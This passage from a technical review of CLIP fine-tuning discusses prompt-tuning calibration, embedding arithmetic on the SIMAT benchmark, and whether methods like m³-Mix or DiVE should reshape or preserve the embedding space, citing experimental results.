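The first pushes each class away from its nearest neighbour, and the second keeps it near its original position. Ahamed and colleagues motivate the first with a proof that two classes with nearly identical embeddings can't have very different probabilities. That limit is too weak to explain much underconfidence, because at CLIP's temperature it would rule out odds of 95 to 5 only for embeddings less than about 1.7 degrees apart.

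In their ablation, the anchor accounts for most of the reduction in ECE on new classes. When they tuned prompts with MaPLe, ECE on new classes was 6.18% without penalties, 6.80% with separation alone, 4.28% with the anchor alone and 4.08% with both. But separation lowered ECE on base classes from 3.29% to 2.49%.

Ahamed and colleagues also compared the remedies across nine prompt-tuning methods. The table shows ECE on the new classes of ten datasets, where zero-shot CLIP scores 4.65%. MMRL, a newer method, was already well calibrated.

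| Remedy | ProDA (%) | MaPLe (%) | MMRL (%) | Average of nine methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.03 | 6.18 | 3.72 | 5.98 |
| DAC | 4.15 | 4.86 | 4.95 | 4.70 |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues' penalties | 3.42 | 4.48 | 6.10 | 4.21 |
| M-PFT | 3.99 | 4.08 | 3.47 | 3.86 |

More than 80% of M-PFT's lead over the February penalties comes from MMRL alone, so the two are closer than their averages suggest. With CoOp, M-PFT lowered ECE from 12.63% to 4.75%, almost exactly the zero-shot level, but accuracy on new classes was still about 2 points below zero-shot CLIP's. Someone who knows a task contains only new classes could therefore use the original prompt instead. The penalties are more useful when base and new classes may appear together.

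Prompt-tuned models seem to stay better calibrated on new styles than on new classes. On ImageNet variants, Ahamed and colleagues measured an ECE of about 4% for zero-shot CLIP, 3% for MaPLe and 2% for MaPLe with M-PFT. They also found MaPLe 8 to 10 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, far more than the usual gain of about 3. The gain may be this large because the tuned models had fewer classes to choose from, which would also make the ECEs hard to compare.

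### Test-time prompt tuning

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) tends to make a model overconfident, because its update lowers the entropy of a prediction whether the favoured class is right or wrong. Several methods add a second objective to the update. According to Ahamed and colleagues, C-TPT optimizes prompts to spread out the text embeddings of the classes, while A-TPT increases the angles between them. Keeping the classes well spread is meant to make unjustified confidence less likely. Sharifdeen and colleagues point out that such methods need extra computation for every image, on top of the large amount TPT already requires.

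This seems to conflict with the M-PFT ablation, in which spreading the classes apart without an anchor raised ECE on new classes. The results may differ because the embeddings move different distances. TPT usually takes one small step and then resets the prompt, so the class embeddings stay near their original positions even without an anchor. Few-shot tuning takes many steps, so spreading the classes apart can move the embeddings much farther. Measuring how far C-TPT moves the class embeddings, and adding an anchor to it, would test this explanation.

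## Does arithmetic on embeddings still work after fine-tuning and on new data?

Classification, retrieval and confidence scores start from the similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding. Embedding arithmetic also uses the difference between two text embeddings. A program can search for "the same scene with a dog instead of a cat" by subtracting the embedding of "cat" from that of "dog", adding the difference to the embedding of a photograph, and retrieving the image nearest to the result. *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models* (2014), which predates CLIP, shows examples in which subtracting "day" from a picture of a building and adding "night" retrieves night scenes.

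Fine-tuning on captioned photographs can make this arithmetic work much better. Little is known about whether it still works when the style or subject changes, because hardly any of the evidence comes from a controlled distribution shift.

### Why arithmetic is harder than classification

Let E_img and E_txt be the two encoders, I the photograph, w₁ the word to remove and w₂ the word to add. The program searches for the image with the highest cosine similarity to

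$$
x=E_{\text{img}}(I)+\lambda\,\big(E_{\text{txt}}(w_2)-E_{\text{txt}}(w_1)\big)
$$

where the scaling factor λ sets the strength of the change. The part in brackets is the text difference vector.

The modality gap doesn't prevent this from working. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models each embedding, before normalisation, as the centre of its modality plus an offset that images and texts share. The text centre appears in both text embeddings, so it cancels in the difference. (After the model scales every embedding to length 1, the cancellation is only approximate.)

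In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers. The first is −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog, the second is −1 for a sofa and 1 for grass, and the third is 2 for every image and −2 for every text. A photograph of a cat on a sofa is (−1, −1, 2), the word "cat" is (−1, 0, −2) and "dog" is (1, 0, −2). Subtracting "cat" from "dog" gives (2, 0, 0), and adding that to the photograph gives (1, −1, 2), the embedding of a photograph of a dog on a sofa.

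Now suppose the text encoder has learned that captions place dogs outdoors more often than cats, so that "dog" is (1, 0.6, −2) and "cat" is (−1, −0.6, −2). The sum becomes (1, 0.2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a dog on grass and 0.87 to a dog on a sofa, so the search changes the background as well as the animal. The same two text vectors still classify all four combinations of animal and background correctly, because classification only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. Arithmetic requires the difference between "cat" and "dog" in text space to match the difference between cats and dogs in image space. A model could therefore still classify accurately even if arithmetic on its embeddings no longer worked.

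### The SIMAT test

*Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual test, SIMAT (Semantic IMage Transformation). It has 5,989 images cropped from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations. Each image is labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, sitting on, chair". Each of the 17,996 queries changes one of these three parts.

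A separate image–text model, OSCAR, decides whether a retrieved image J fits the target caption T. The search counts as a success if OSCAR gives the match a probability P above 0.5, and the SIMAT score is the weighted share of successes:

$$
S=\sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[P(J_i,T_i)>0.5\big]
$$

The weights μ reduce the influence of common changes such as "man" to "woman". The team also dropped queries whose original image already fitted the target caption, and excluded the original image from the search results.

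The SIMAT score depends only on the subject, relation and object in the retrieved image. If the original image shows a cat on a sunny lawn and the requested change is from cat to dog, an image of a dog on a lawn in the rain can still count as a success. SIMAT is therefore a better measure of whether the requested change happened than of whether everything else stayed the same.

| Method | λ | SIMAT score (%) |
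|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 1 | 15.9 |
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 3 | 35.4 |
| Replace the image by its closest caption, then add the difference | – | 39.7 |
| Search with the target caption itself | – | 65.9 |
| CLIP with extra layers trained on COCO | 1 | 48.2 |

Without fine-tuning, CLIP does poorly at λ = 1, the value that should work if text and image differences match. Tripling the text difference more than doubles the score, which suggests the difference often points in a useful direction but is too short to move the result away from images like the original. Even then, using a caption's embedding in place of the image's works better.

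### What fine-tuning changes

For the last row of the table, Couairon and colleagues froze both encoders and trained one linear layer after each on COCO's captioned photographs, using CLIP's contrastive loss. The score depended heavily on the temperature τ. It was highest at τ = 0.1, with the best λ at exactly 1, while retrieval on COCO was best at τ = 0.01.

The loss function may explain this. For the right caption to have odds of twenty to one over a wrong one, its cosine similarity must be 0.03 higher at τ = 0.01 but 0.3 higher at τ = 0.1, so training at the higher temperature has to move embeddings with different meanings much farther apart. That could make the differences between text embeddings long enough that they no longer need the extra scaling.

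Some of the gain comes from a general improvement on this kind of photograph, since searching with the target caption also improved, from 65.9% to 75.4%. But retrieval and embedding arithmetic are clearly different abilities. Replacing CLIP's image encoder with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lowered Recall@1 for finding COCO captions from 45.2% to 25.4%, but lowered the SIMAT score only from 48.2% to 44.5%.

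Text embeddings with a more regular structure didn't improve SIMAT scores. With FastText, which represents a sentence as a weighted sum of word vectors, adding a difference vector to a caption's embedding found the right new caption 94.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for CLIP's fine-tuned text encoder. But FastText's SIMAT score was 47.5%, about the same as CLIP's 48.2%. The transfer from text to images seems to be the weak point.

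Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, changed the loss instead of the temperature. They call the modality gap a "contrastive gap", because it also appeared when they trained two image encoders on pairs of identical images. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO with two kinds of added term. For image embeddings uᵢ and text embeddings vᵢ, these are

$$
L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert^2,\qquad
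L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\exp\big(-2\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2\big)\Big)
$$

The first term pulls each image towards its own caption. The second spreads the images over the sphere, and a matching term does the same for the texts. At λ = 1, the SIMAT score was 36.0% with CLIP's loss alone and 42.2% with these terms. Adding a term that pushes images away from other images' captions raised the score to 42.5%, but without error bars, a 0.3-point difference is too small to count as an improvement.

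The wider spread of the embeddings is at least as likely to explain the better arithmetic as the smaller gap, which Fahim and colleagues credit. Their experiment can't separate the gap's effect from that of the other changes, and a constant gap largely cancels out when one text embedding is subtracted from another. A wider spread would also fit the effect of a higher temperature in the 2021 study. Fahim and colleagues kept τ at 0.01, so they didn't test whether the added terms still help at 0.1.

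The team replaced CLIP's final projection layers with smaller, randomly initialised ones, and the resulting 128-dimensional models classified only 13% to 15% of ImageNet images correctly. They report no SIMAT score for CLIP before fine-tuning, so the 6-point gain is the difference between two fine-tuning methods and doesn't show how well embedding arithmetic survived fine-tuning. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) also reports SIMAT scores after fine-tuning on Flickr30k and COCO.

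SIMAT is close to an in-distribution test for all these models, because its images come from Visual Genome, which took its photographs from COCO. None of the three studies reports a SIMAT score for a model fine-tuned on class names, the kind of training that greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy on other tasks.

### Training on described differences

A more direct approach is to train on differences. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, had a language model compare the captions of two COCO images and describe how the images differ, for example in the size and colour of the animals they show. From 1,000 images they obtained about 560,000 usable descriptions. Their method, PC-CLIP, keeps the image encoder frozen and trains the text encoder to bring the embedding of the description close to the difference between the two image embeddings:

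$$
E_{\text{txt}}(\text{description of the difference})\approx E_{\text{img}}(I_1)-E_{\text{img}}(I_2)
$$

PC-CLIP's training doesn't quite match SIMAT, because it pairs the difference between two image embeddings with the embedding of one sentence, while SIMAT uses the difference between two text embeddings. The paper's main test is closer to the training task. The model gets two images and a statement such as "The first flower is yellow, while the second is blue", and must decide which image comes first. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

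| Test | CLIP (%) | CLIP fine-tuned on COCO captions (%) | PC-CLIP, COCO differences (%) | PC-CLIP, bird differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal attributes | 51.7 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 46.8 |
| Animal sizes | 54.9 | 55.1 | 67.4 | 83.3 |
| Bird descriptions | 53.3 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Flower colours | 53.0 | 53.6 | 64.9 | 72.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same COCO images barely helped, so the gain comes from the descriptions of differences. The gain also carried over to flowers and birds, and Sam and colleagues treat the birds as a distribution shift. A second version, trained only on differences between birds, did even better on animal sizes and flower colours but fell below chance on the long lists of animal attributes. So the learned directions transfer to some new subjects, but which ones depends strongly on the training data.

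The evidence on arithmetic is weaker. The team added the text embedding of a colour or other attribute to that of an object, gave the sum to an image generator, and had a language model rate the pictures from 1 to 5. PC-CLIP raised the average from 1.75 to 2.33. A score of 3 means the picture shows the object but ignores the attribute, so the typical result was still poor. The test also didn't include adding the difference between two text embeddings to an image embedding.

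PC-CLIP gained its new ability without losing much zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points on four of five datasets and fell by 1.6 points on the fifth, which covers bird species.

### Several objects in one vector

Most SIMAT queries change one thing in a scene, but real searches often describe several objects, each with its own attributes. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested searches of this kind on 1,000 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR-HOPE, with queries such as "a photo of a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube".

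CLIP's Recall@10 was 23.0% with the whole sentence as the query. It fell to 9.4% when the query was instead the average of one vector per object, each adjusted with text differences. On real photographs from Visual Genome, the same change lowered Recall@10 from 25.9% to 20.8%.

When CLIP had attached a colour, material or size to the wrong object, adding the right difference between text embeddings to that object's vector corrected the error in all 314 cases. But Recall@10 in the search for the whole scene fell to 14.4%. When several objects were adjusted at once, 998 of the 1,000 queries got worse on at least one attribute.

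Averaging loses information even if the embeddings are perfectly regular. Suppose that "red sphere" is exactly the sum r + s of a vector for red and one for sphere, and "blue cube" is b + c. Then

$$
\tfrac12\big[(r+s)+(b+c)\big]=\tfrac12\big[(b+s)+(r+c)\big]
$$

so a red sphere with a blue cube gets the same query vector as a blue sphere with a red cube. The additive structure that makes it easy to swap a cat for a dog also makes it impossible to tell which colour belongs to which object.

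Keeping the objects separate avoids this. Prakash and colleagues matched the objects in the query one by one with those in each candidate image and more than doubled CLIP's Recall@10. But they took the candidates' objects from the dataset's annotations, which ordinary photo collections don't have.

CLIP's embeddings may contain more information about which attribute goes with which object than its similarity scores reflect. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the image and text embeddings each contain this information but represent it differently. After a learned linear transformation of the text embeddings, images matched their correct captions clearly better than rearranged ones.

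These failures occurred without any fine-tuning. The drop was larger on the generated scenes than on photographs, but the two tests differ in objects and queries as well as style, so the larger drop doesn't show an effect of distribution shift.

### Analogies in text and in pictures

Arithmetic that combines text and image embeddings would be easier if the same analogies held in both. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The text test used embeddings of the words, and the vision test represented each of 746 concepts by the average embedding of about 5 to 10 pictures. The correct answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model.

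CLIP's text encoders were the worst of the text models, but its image encoders were the best of the vision models. Gideoni and colleagues think that training on image-text pairs pulls each encoder towards the other modality. If so, contrastive training makes text embeddings somewhat less regular and image embeddings somewhat more regular.

They also prove when a linear map can take every concept's text vector v to its image vector w. Such a map exists exactly when every linear relation among the text vectors also holds among the image vectors:

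$$
\sum_i a_i v_i=0\;\Longrightarrow\;\sum_i a_i w_i=0
$$

The analogy v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman = 0 is one such relation. If it holds for the word embeddings but not for the image embeddings, no linear map from words to images can be correct for all four concepts. The theorem concerns exact relations, and real analogies are approximate, so it rules out a perfect map but not a useful one.

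The comparison also favours text, because the analogies come from a test designed for word embeddings. Many involve countries and cities, and a handful of pictures can't represent France as well as a dog. The 30-point gap is therefore weak evidence about SIMAT's more visual changes.

### The few controlled tests

A controlled test of embedding arithmetic would make the same change, such as cat to dog, in photographs and in sketches and compare the success rates. None of the studies above did this. Three other studies changed the data in a controlled way but measured something related.

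In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study what embeddings must look like for a linear classifier trained on only some combinations of familiar concepts to recognise all of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever valid training set it had. They prove that, when each concept has two values, every embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference between one concept's two vectors must be at right angles to the difference for any other concept. The vector from cat to dog is then the same on a sofa as on grass, as embedding arithmetic requires.

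Real models have this structure only in part. Across CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only model DINO, accuracy on unseen combinations was higher when the embeddings were closer to this structure. This is the best evidence that regular geometry and robustness are related, but it is a correlation. It also covers only differences between image embeddings, and the difference between two text embeddings could still point in another direction.

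The experiment closest to arithmetic under a natural shift is from Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*. Their method, LADS, starts with labelled photographs of birds and prepares a classifier for paintings without using any paintings. A small network f moves each photograph's embedding z in the direction of the text difference between "a painting of a puffin" and "a photo of a puffin", by minimising

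$$
1-\cos\big(f(z)-z,\;t_{\text{painting}}-t_{\text{photo}}\big)
$$

Dunlap and colleagues then train a linear classifier on the original and moved embeddings together. They train the network that moves the embeddings with a loss that SIMAT's formula would make exactly zero. But when they used this loss alone, the moved embeddings lost some class information and became too similar to one another. They therefore added a second loss, which penalises moved embeddings that CLIP, using its text prompts, can no longer classify as the correct bird.

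Using both losses raised accuracy on the unseen styles by 1% to 3% over other ways of adapting CLIP, on bird paintings and on DomainNet, where the training images were sketches. So the difference between the text embeddings of two styles is useful for changing the style of image embeddings, as long as something else preserves the class information.

In the third test, Gideoni and colleagues trained a layer to connect a frozen image classifier with a frozen language model, leaving a few concepts that both models had already learned out of the paired training data. The combined model matched pictures of those concepts to the right text only 3.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the training pairs included them. The figures are imprecise because there were so few concepts, and the model wasn't CLIP, but the drop is far too large to be chance. It suggests that a text direction may correspond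 to little in image space for subjects missing from the paired data.

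## Should fine-tuning reshape the embedding space or preserve it?

Fine-tuning on COCO improved embedding arithmetic, probably because it spread the embeddings out, but penalties that keep embeddings near their original positions protected accuracy under shift. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* recommends rearranging CLIP's space, on the grounds that CLIP leaves much of it empty. Suzuki and colleagues instead recommend keeping the pre-trained arrangement, because they think CLIP's ability to generalise depends on it. Two other studies tried both ideas on the same training data. Reshaping alone greatly reduced zero-shot accuracy in both, and the method that kept the most accuracy combined some reshaping with strong regularisation towards the original model.

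### Alignment and uniformity

CLIP's image and text embeddings form two clusters with a wide empty region between them. The mixup team found that both clusters were still there after ordinary fine-tuning. They describe the problem with two measures, for which higher is better. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image i and $v_i$ for that of its caption, these are

$$
\text{Alignment}=-\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert^2-\min_{k\ne i}\lVert u_i-v_k\rVert^2\Big],\qquad
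\text{Uniformity}=-\log\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[\exp\big(-2\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2\big)\Big]
$$

Alignment is the average difference between an image's squared distance to the nearest wrong caption and its squared distance to the right one. For unit vectors u and v, the squared distance is 2 − 2u·v, so alignment is twice the average margin in cosine similarity. If the right caption scores 0.30 and the best wrong one 0.27, the image contributes 0.06. The team dropped an older definition, which uses only the distance to the right caption, after finding that it wasn't directly related to performance.

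Uniformity should be high when embeddings cover the sphere evenly. But this version averages only over image–text pairs, so it also rises when the image embeddings move away from the text embeddings. Embeddings spread evenly over a sphere with 512 dimensions would score about 4. If every image sat at one pole and every text at the opposite pole, the score would be 8. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the embeddings are spread evenly.

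### Mixed vectors as hard negatives

The contrastive loss provides little training signal once the right caption scores clearly higher than the others. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, and the gradient almost disappears. To keep learning, the model needs hard negatives, which are wrong answers that score close to the right one.

Geodesic mixup makes them by blending an image embedding a with a text embedding b:

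$$
m_\lambda(a,b)=\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b,\qquad \theta=\arccos(a\cdot b)
$$

The mixing ratio λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result lies on the shortest arc between the two vectors, so it has length 1 like every other embedding. For image i, the loss keeps the right caption but replaces each wrong caption with a blend of another image and its caption:

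$$
L_{\text{mix}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(u_i\cdot m_\lambda(u_j,v_j)/\tau)}
$$

A matching term does the same for texts. The blends are hard negatives because images and texts form two separate clusters. Suppose two unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.15 to the other's. An equal blend of the second photograph and its caption then has a similarity of 0.40 to the first photograph, compared with 0.3 for the first photograph's own caption. To lower the loss, the model must move the photograph closer to its caption or farther from other photographs. Fahim and colleagues point out that CLIP's own loss doesn't directly push photographs apart, because an image's negatives are all texts.

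The full method, m³-Mix, adds three losses with simpler blends to the ordinary contrastive loss and the loss above. One blends two images, one blends two captions, and one blends two images and, in the same proportions, their two captions.

### The limiting result

The team supports the method with a result about very low temperatures. For a large enough batch,

$$
L_{\text{CLIP}}+L_{\text{mix}}\;\simeq\;-(\text{Alignment}+\text{Uniformity})\qquad\text{as }\tau\to0^+
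$$

so minimising the combined loss should improve both measures. The proof relies on two conditions beyond the batch size. For the alignment part, some wrong caption must score higher than the right one. For the uniformity part, the blends must score higher than the right caption.

The measurements support the second condition early in training, when almost all the blends outscored the right caption. That share fell later but never reached zero. The first condition fits the measurements poorly, because throughout fine-tuning the right caption was on average more similar to the image than the hardest wrong caption in the batch.

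The uniformity step is also loose. Expanding the square gives

$$
\text{Uniformity}=4-\log\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/0.25)\big]
$$

which has the form of a contrastive denominator at a temperature of 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, such a denominator depends only on the single hardest negative, and the even spread of all the others stops mattering. The proof also replaces the captions in the formula with blends and drops the right caption's score along the way. A separate theorem that the blends are harder than ordinary negatives covers only vectors on a circle, while CLIP's have hundreds of dimensions. The theory is therefore a reason to try the method, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

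### What mixup achieved

For retrieval, the team fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Flickr30k or COCO and tested it on the same dataset. The table shows Recall@1 in percent.

| Method | Flickr30k, text from image | Flickr30k, image from text | COCO, text from image | COCO, image from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 71.1 | 68.5 | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 81.2 | 80.7 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
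| Contrastive fine-tuning, τ = 0.05 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| m³-Mix | 82.3 | 82.7 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| m³-Mix, τ = 0.05 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 40.4 | 42.0 |

Averaged over the four columns, the best version of m³-Mix beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 points. Raising the temperature to 0.05 without any mixing gained 2.7 points, only 0.4 less. A higher temperature also makes more wrong captions count in the loss, so this result fits the team's view that CLIP has too few hard negatives. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse at τ = 0.10 than at the default temperature. The team warns that raising alignment and uniformity too far harmed retrieval in some cases.

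Fine-tuning with m³-Mix slightly improved calibration on Flickr30k. The expected calibration error for finding captions was 1.90% before fine-tuning, 2.26% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.54% with m³-Mix. For finding images, it was 1.88%, 2.00% and 1.58%, respectively.

None of these tests involves much distribution shift. To test robustness to shift, the team fine-tuned on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested on four variants: ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch. The last column shows the average result across the four.

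| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of the four variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 62.1 | 47.8 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| m³-Mix | 67.1 | 43.8 |
| m³-Mix, τ = 0.05 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| LP-FT | 68.2 | 46.3 |
| LP-FT with m³-Mix | 68.6 | 47.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 69.0 | 48.4 |
| WiSE-FT with m³-Mix | 69.7 | 49.7 |
| MaPLe | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| MaPLe with m³-Mix | 65.8 | 50.4 |

m³-Mix alone reduced the damage from fine-tuning but still left the model less accurate under shift than the original CLIP. On ImageNet-A, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 20.8%. The loss looks smaller in the paper's average because that average includes ImageNet itself. On that measure, m³-Mix scored 48.45%, or 49.80% at the higher temperature, compared with 46.70% for contrastive fine-tuning and 50.67% for the original model.

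Mixup beat the original CLIP under shift only when combined with WiSE-FT or MaPLe, which both keep much of the original model. Adding mixup to WiSE-FT raised the average across the five sets by about 1.2 points, to 53.69%, but adding it to MaPLe brought no improvement.

It is also unclear whether blending images with captions explains the improvement. Adding only these blends to contrastive fine-tuning raised the average on the variants from 42.0% to 43.0%. Blending images with images and captions with captions raised it to 43.6%, even though this puts nothing in the region between the two clusters.

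Reshaping helped most where the original space suited the task poorly. The original model classified 13.6% of house-number photographs correctly. Contrastive fine-tuning with 16 images per class raised this to 45.0%, and m³-Mix at τ = 0.05 raised it to 60.9%. Adding only the image–caption blends raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on aircraft types from 60.6% to 69.1%. The method also helped to align BERT, a text model, and a ResNet-50, which had never shared an embedding space. Recall@1 for finding captions on Flickr30k rose from 28.7% to 31.9%, though here too a higher temperature alone did almost as well, at 31.5%.

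Results for embedding arithmetic were mixed. Compared with the ordinary loss, m³-Mix raised the SIMAT score from 42.3% to 44.4% after fine-tuning on COCO but lowered it from 40.8% to 38.9% after fine-tuning on Flickr30k. All four scores were above the original CLIP's roughly 34.5%.

### The case for preserving the geometry

Suzuki and colleagues want fine-tuning to leave the positions of embeddings relative to one another as they were. Their method, DiVE (Difference Vector Equalization), fine-tunes on the target task with FLYP's contrastive loss and adds a constraint on a separate reference set of captioned images. For each reference image and caption, it computes a difference vector, the new embedding minus the old one:

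$$
\delta_i^{\text{img}}=u_i^{\text{new}}-u_i^{\text{old}},\qquad \delta_i^{\text{txt}}=v_i^{\text{new}}-v_i^{\text{old}}
$$

If all these vectors were equal, every embedding would move by the same amount in the same direction, and all the distances between embeddings would stay the same. DiVE approaches this with two losses. The average vector loss pulls each difference vector towards a running average m, and the pairwise vector loss makes each image move with its own caption:

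$$
L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1B\sum_i\Big(\lVert\delta_i^{\text{img}}-m\rVert^2+\lVert\delta_i^{\text{txt}}-m\rVert^2\Big),\qquad
L_{\text{pair}}=\frac1B\sum_i\lVert\delta_i^{\text{img}}-\delta_i^{\text{txt}}\rVert^2
$$

B is the number of reference pairs in a batch. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus 1,000 times the sum of these two.

The team used representation similarity analysis to check whether the method preserves the geometry. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings from Flickr8K, a small captioned dataset, once with the old model and once with the new one. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. The table compares this score with accuracy after fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

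| Method | Similarity score | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted sets (%) | Ten other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 1 | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| FLYP | 0.825 | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| SnD | 0.847 | 82.4 | 60.7 | 54.4 |
| FLYP with replay | 0.850 | 82.1 | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| DiVE with cosines in place of vectors | 0.949 | 82.4 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| DiVE, pairwise loss only | 0.976 | 82.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
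| DiVE, average loss only | 0.978 | 82.4 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| DiVE | 0.981 | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

"Replay" means also applying the contrastive loss to the reference pairs. SnD, a continual learning method, penalises any movement of the reference images' embeddings. The cosine version only requires every embedding to rotate by the same angle, in any direction.

Among the seven fine-tuned models, a higher similarity score always went with higher accuracy on both the shifted sets and the other tasks. This is the best evidence for preserving the geometry, but it is a correlation. The model that was not fine-tuned had a perfect similarity score and the lowest accuracy on the shifted sets, so preserving the geometry appears to help when the model is also learning the task.

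DiVE lost only 2.3 points on the ten other datasets, while FLYP lost 16.5. Accuracy on flower species was 66.0% with DiVE and 39.7% with FLYP, though DiVE's accuracy on car models still fell from 64.7% to 55.5%. DiVE also did better with a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, scoring 70.1% on other tasks compared with 55.4% for FLYP.

Under shift, DiVE's advantage over simpler methods is small. On the four variants other than ObjectNet, DiVE averaged 64.7%, while WiSE-FT with equal weights averaged 64.4% in Wortsman and colleagues' original experiments. Averaging DiVE's weights with the pre-trained ones gave 63.5% on all five sets and 64.6% on other tasks. FLYP with averaging reached 62.3% on the five sets and 57.3% on the other tasks, but the mixing coefficient was chosen by ImageNet accuracy, which tends to keep too little of the pre-trained model.

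### How much comes from the reference data?

DiVE normally uses CC3M, about 3 million captioned web images, as its reference set. Plain FLYP doesn't use these images. FLYP with replay uses them without DiVE's geometric constraint, and it achieved about half of DiVE's gain over FLYP on the shifted sets and about 60% of the gain on other tasks. After fine-tuning on wildlife-camera images, plain FLYP scored 51.0% on other tasks, replay 62.3% and DiVE 65.3%. DiVE's advantage over replay was clearer on the wildlife task itself, where replay lowered FLYP's score on familiar cameras from 52.2 to 48.5 and DiVE raised it to 53.1. On new cameras, DiVE scored 37.2 and FLYP 35.6.

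A larger reference set helps DiVE up to a point. With the 8,000 images of Flickr8K, it scored 60.6% on the shifted sets and 55.2% on other tasks. With the 118,000 images of COCO, it scored 62.3% and 62.2%, close to its results with CC3M, even though COCO has only about 4% as many images. With CC3M, DiVE needed 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP and took 64% longer per pass through ImageNet.

The two losses overlap, which may be why combining them added less than a point on either measure. If an image and its caption both move by nearly the average vector, they also move together, so a low average loss guarantees a low pairwise loss. The reverse doesn't hold, because different pairs could move in different directions, so it is surprising that the pairwise loss alone preserved the geometry almost as well.

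Suzuki and colleagues credit DiVE's lead over SnD to its flexibility, since the embeddings may move as long as they move together. But they also report that the difference vectors had an average length of only 0.0001 to 0.001, which would mean that DiVE allows almost no movement. Its lead may instead come from constraining texts as well as images, or from the constraint's weight, which was 1,000 for DiVE and 1 for SnD. They report, without giving figures, that a stronger constraint in SnD improved the similarity score and accuracy on other tasks but severely lowered ImageNet accuracy.

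Measurements by Chopra and colleagues give some further support to preserving the embedding space. Among the fine-tuning methods they compared, those that moved farther from the pre-trained weights tended to lose more zero-shot accuracy (r = −0.82). However, three of the four methods that moved farthest train on adversarial attacks, which could cause the loss by itself. Class positions were also more stable with WiSE-FT, which stayed closer to the pre-trained weights than plain fine-tuning did. The cosine similarity between each class's average embedding on ordinary images and on shifted images was 0.91 with WiSE-FT and 0.84 after plain fine-tuning.

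### Tests of both ideas on the same data

Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 for one pass over COCO with several losses, including mixup with the image–caption blends. They tested zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets and retrieval on Flickr30k, which wasn't used for training. Their uniformity measure covers all pairs of embeddings, including pairs of images, and lower values mean a more even spread.

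| Training on COCO | Twelve datasets (%) | Recall@5, image from text (%) | Recall@5, text from image (%) | Uniformity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 41.0 | 44.6 | 0.090 |
| Contrastive loss | 45.8 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 0.214 |
| Mixup | 46.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 0.202 |
| Self-distillation | 52.9 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 0.090 |
| Hybrid distillation | 53.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 0.097 |
| CLIP-Refine | 54.7 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 0.050 |

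Fine-tuning with mixup lowered zero-shot accuracy by 6 points, almost as much as the ordinary contrastive loss did. It also made the space less uniform, although mixup is meant to make it more uniform. The mixup team reports an improvement in uniformity, but it measured the spread on the kind of data it fine-tuned on, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used a dataset absent from training. Mixup may spread out the embeddings of familiar captions and images without doing the same for others.

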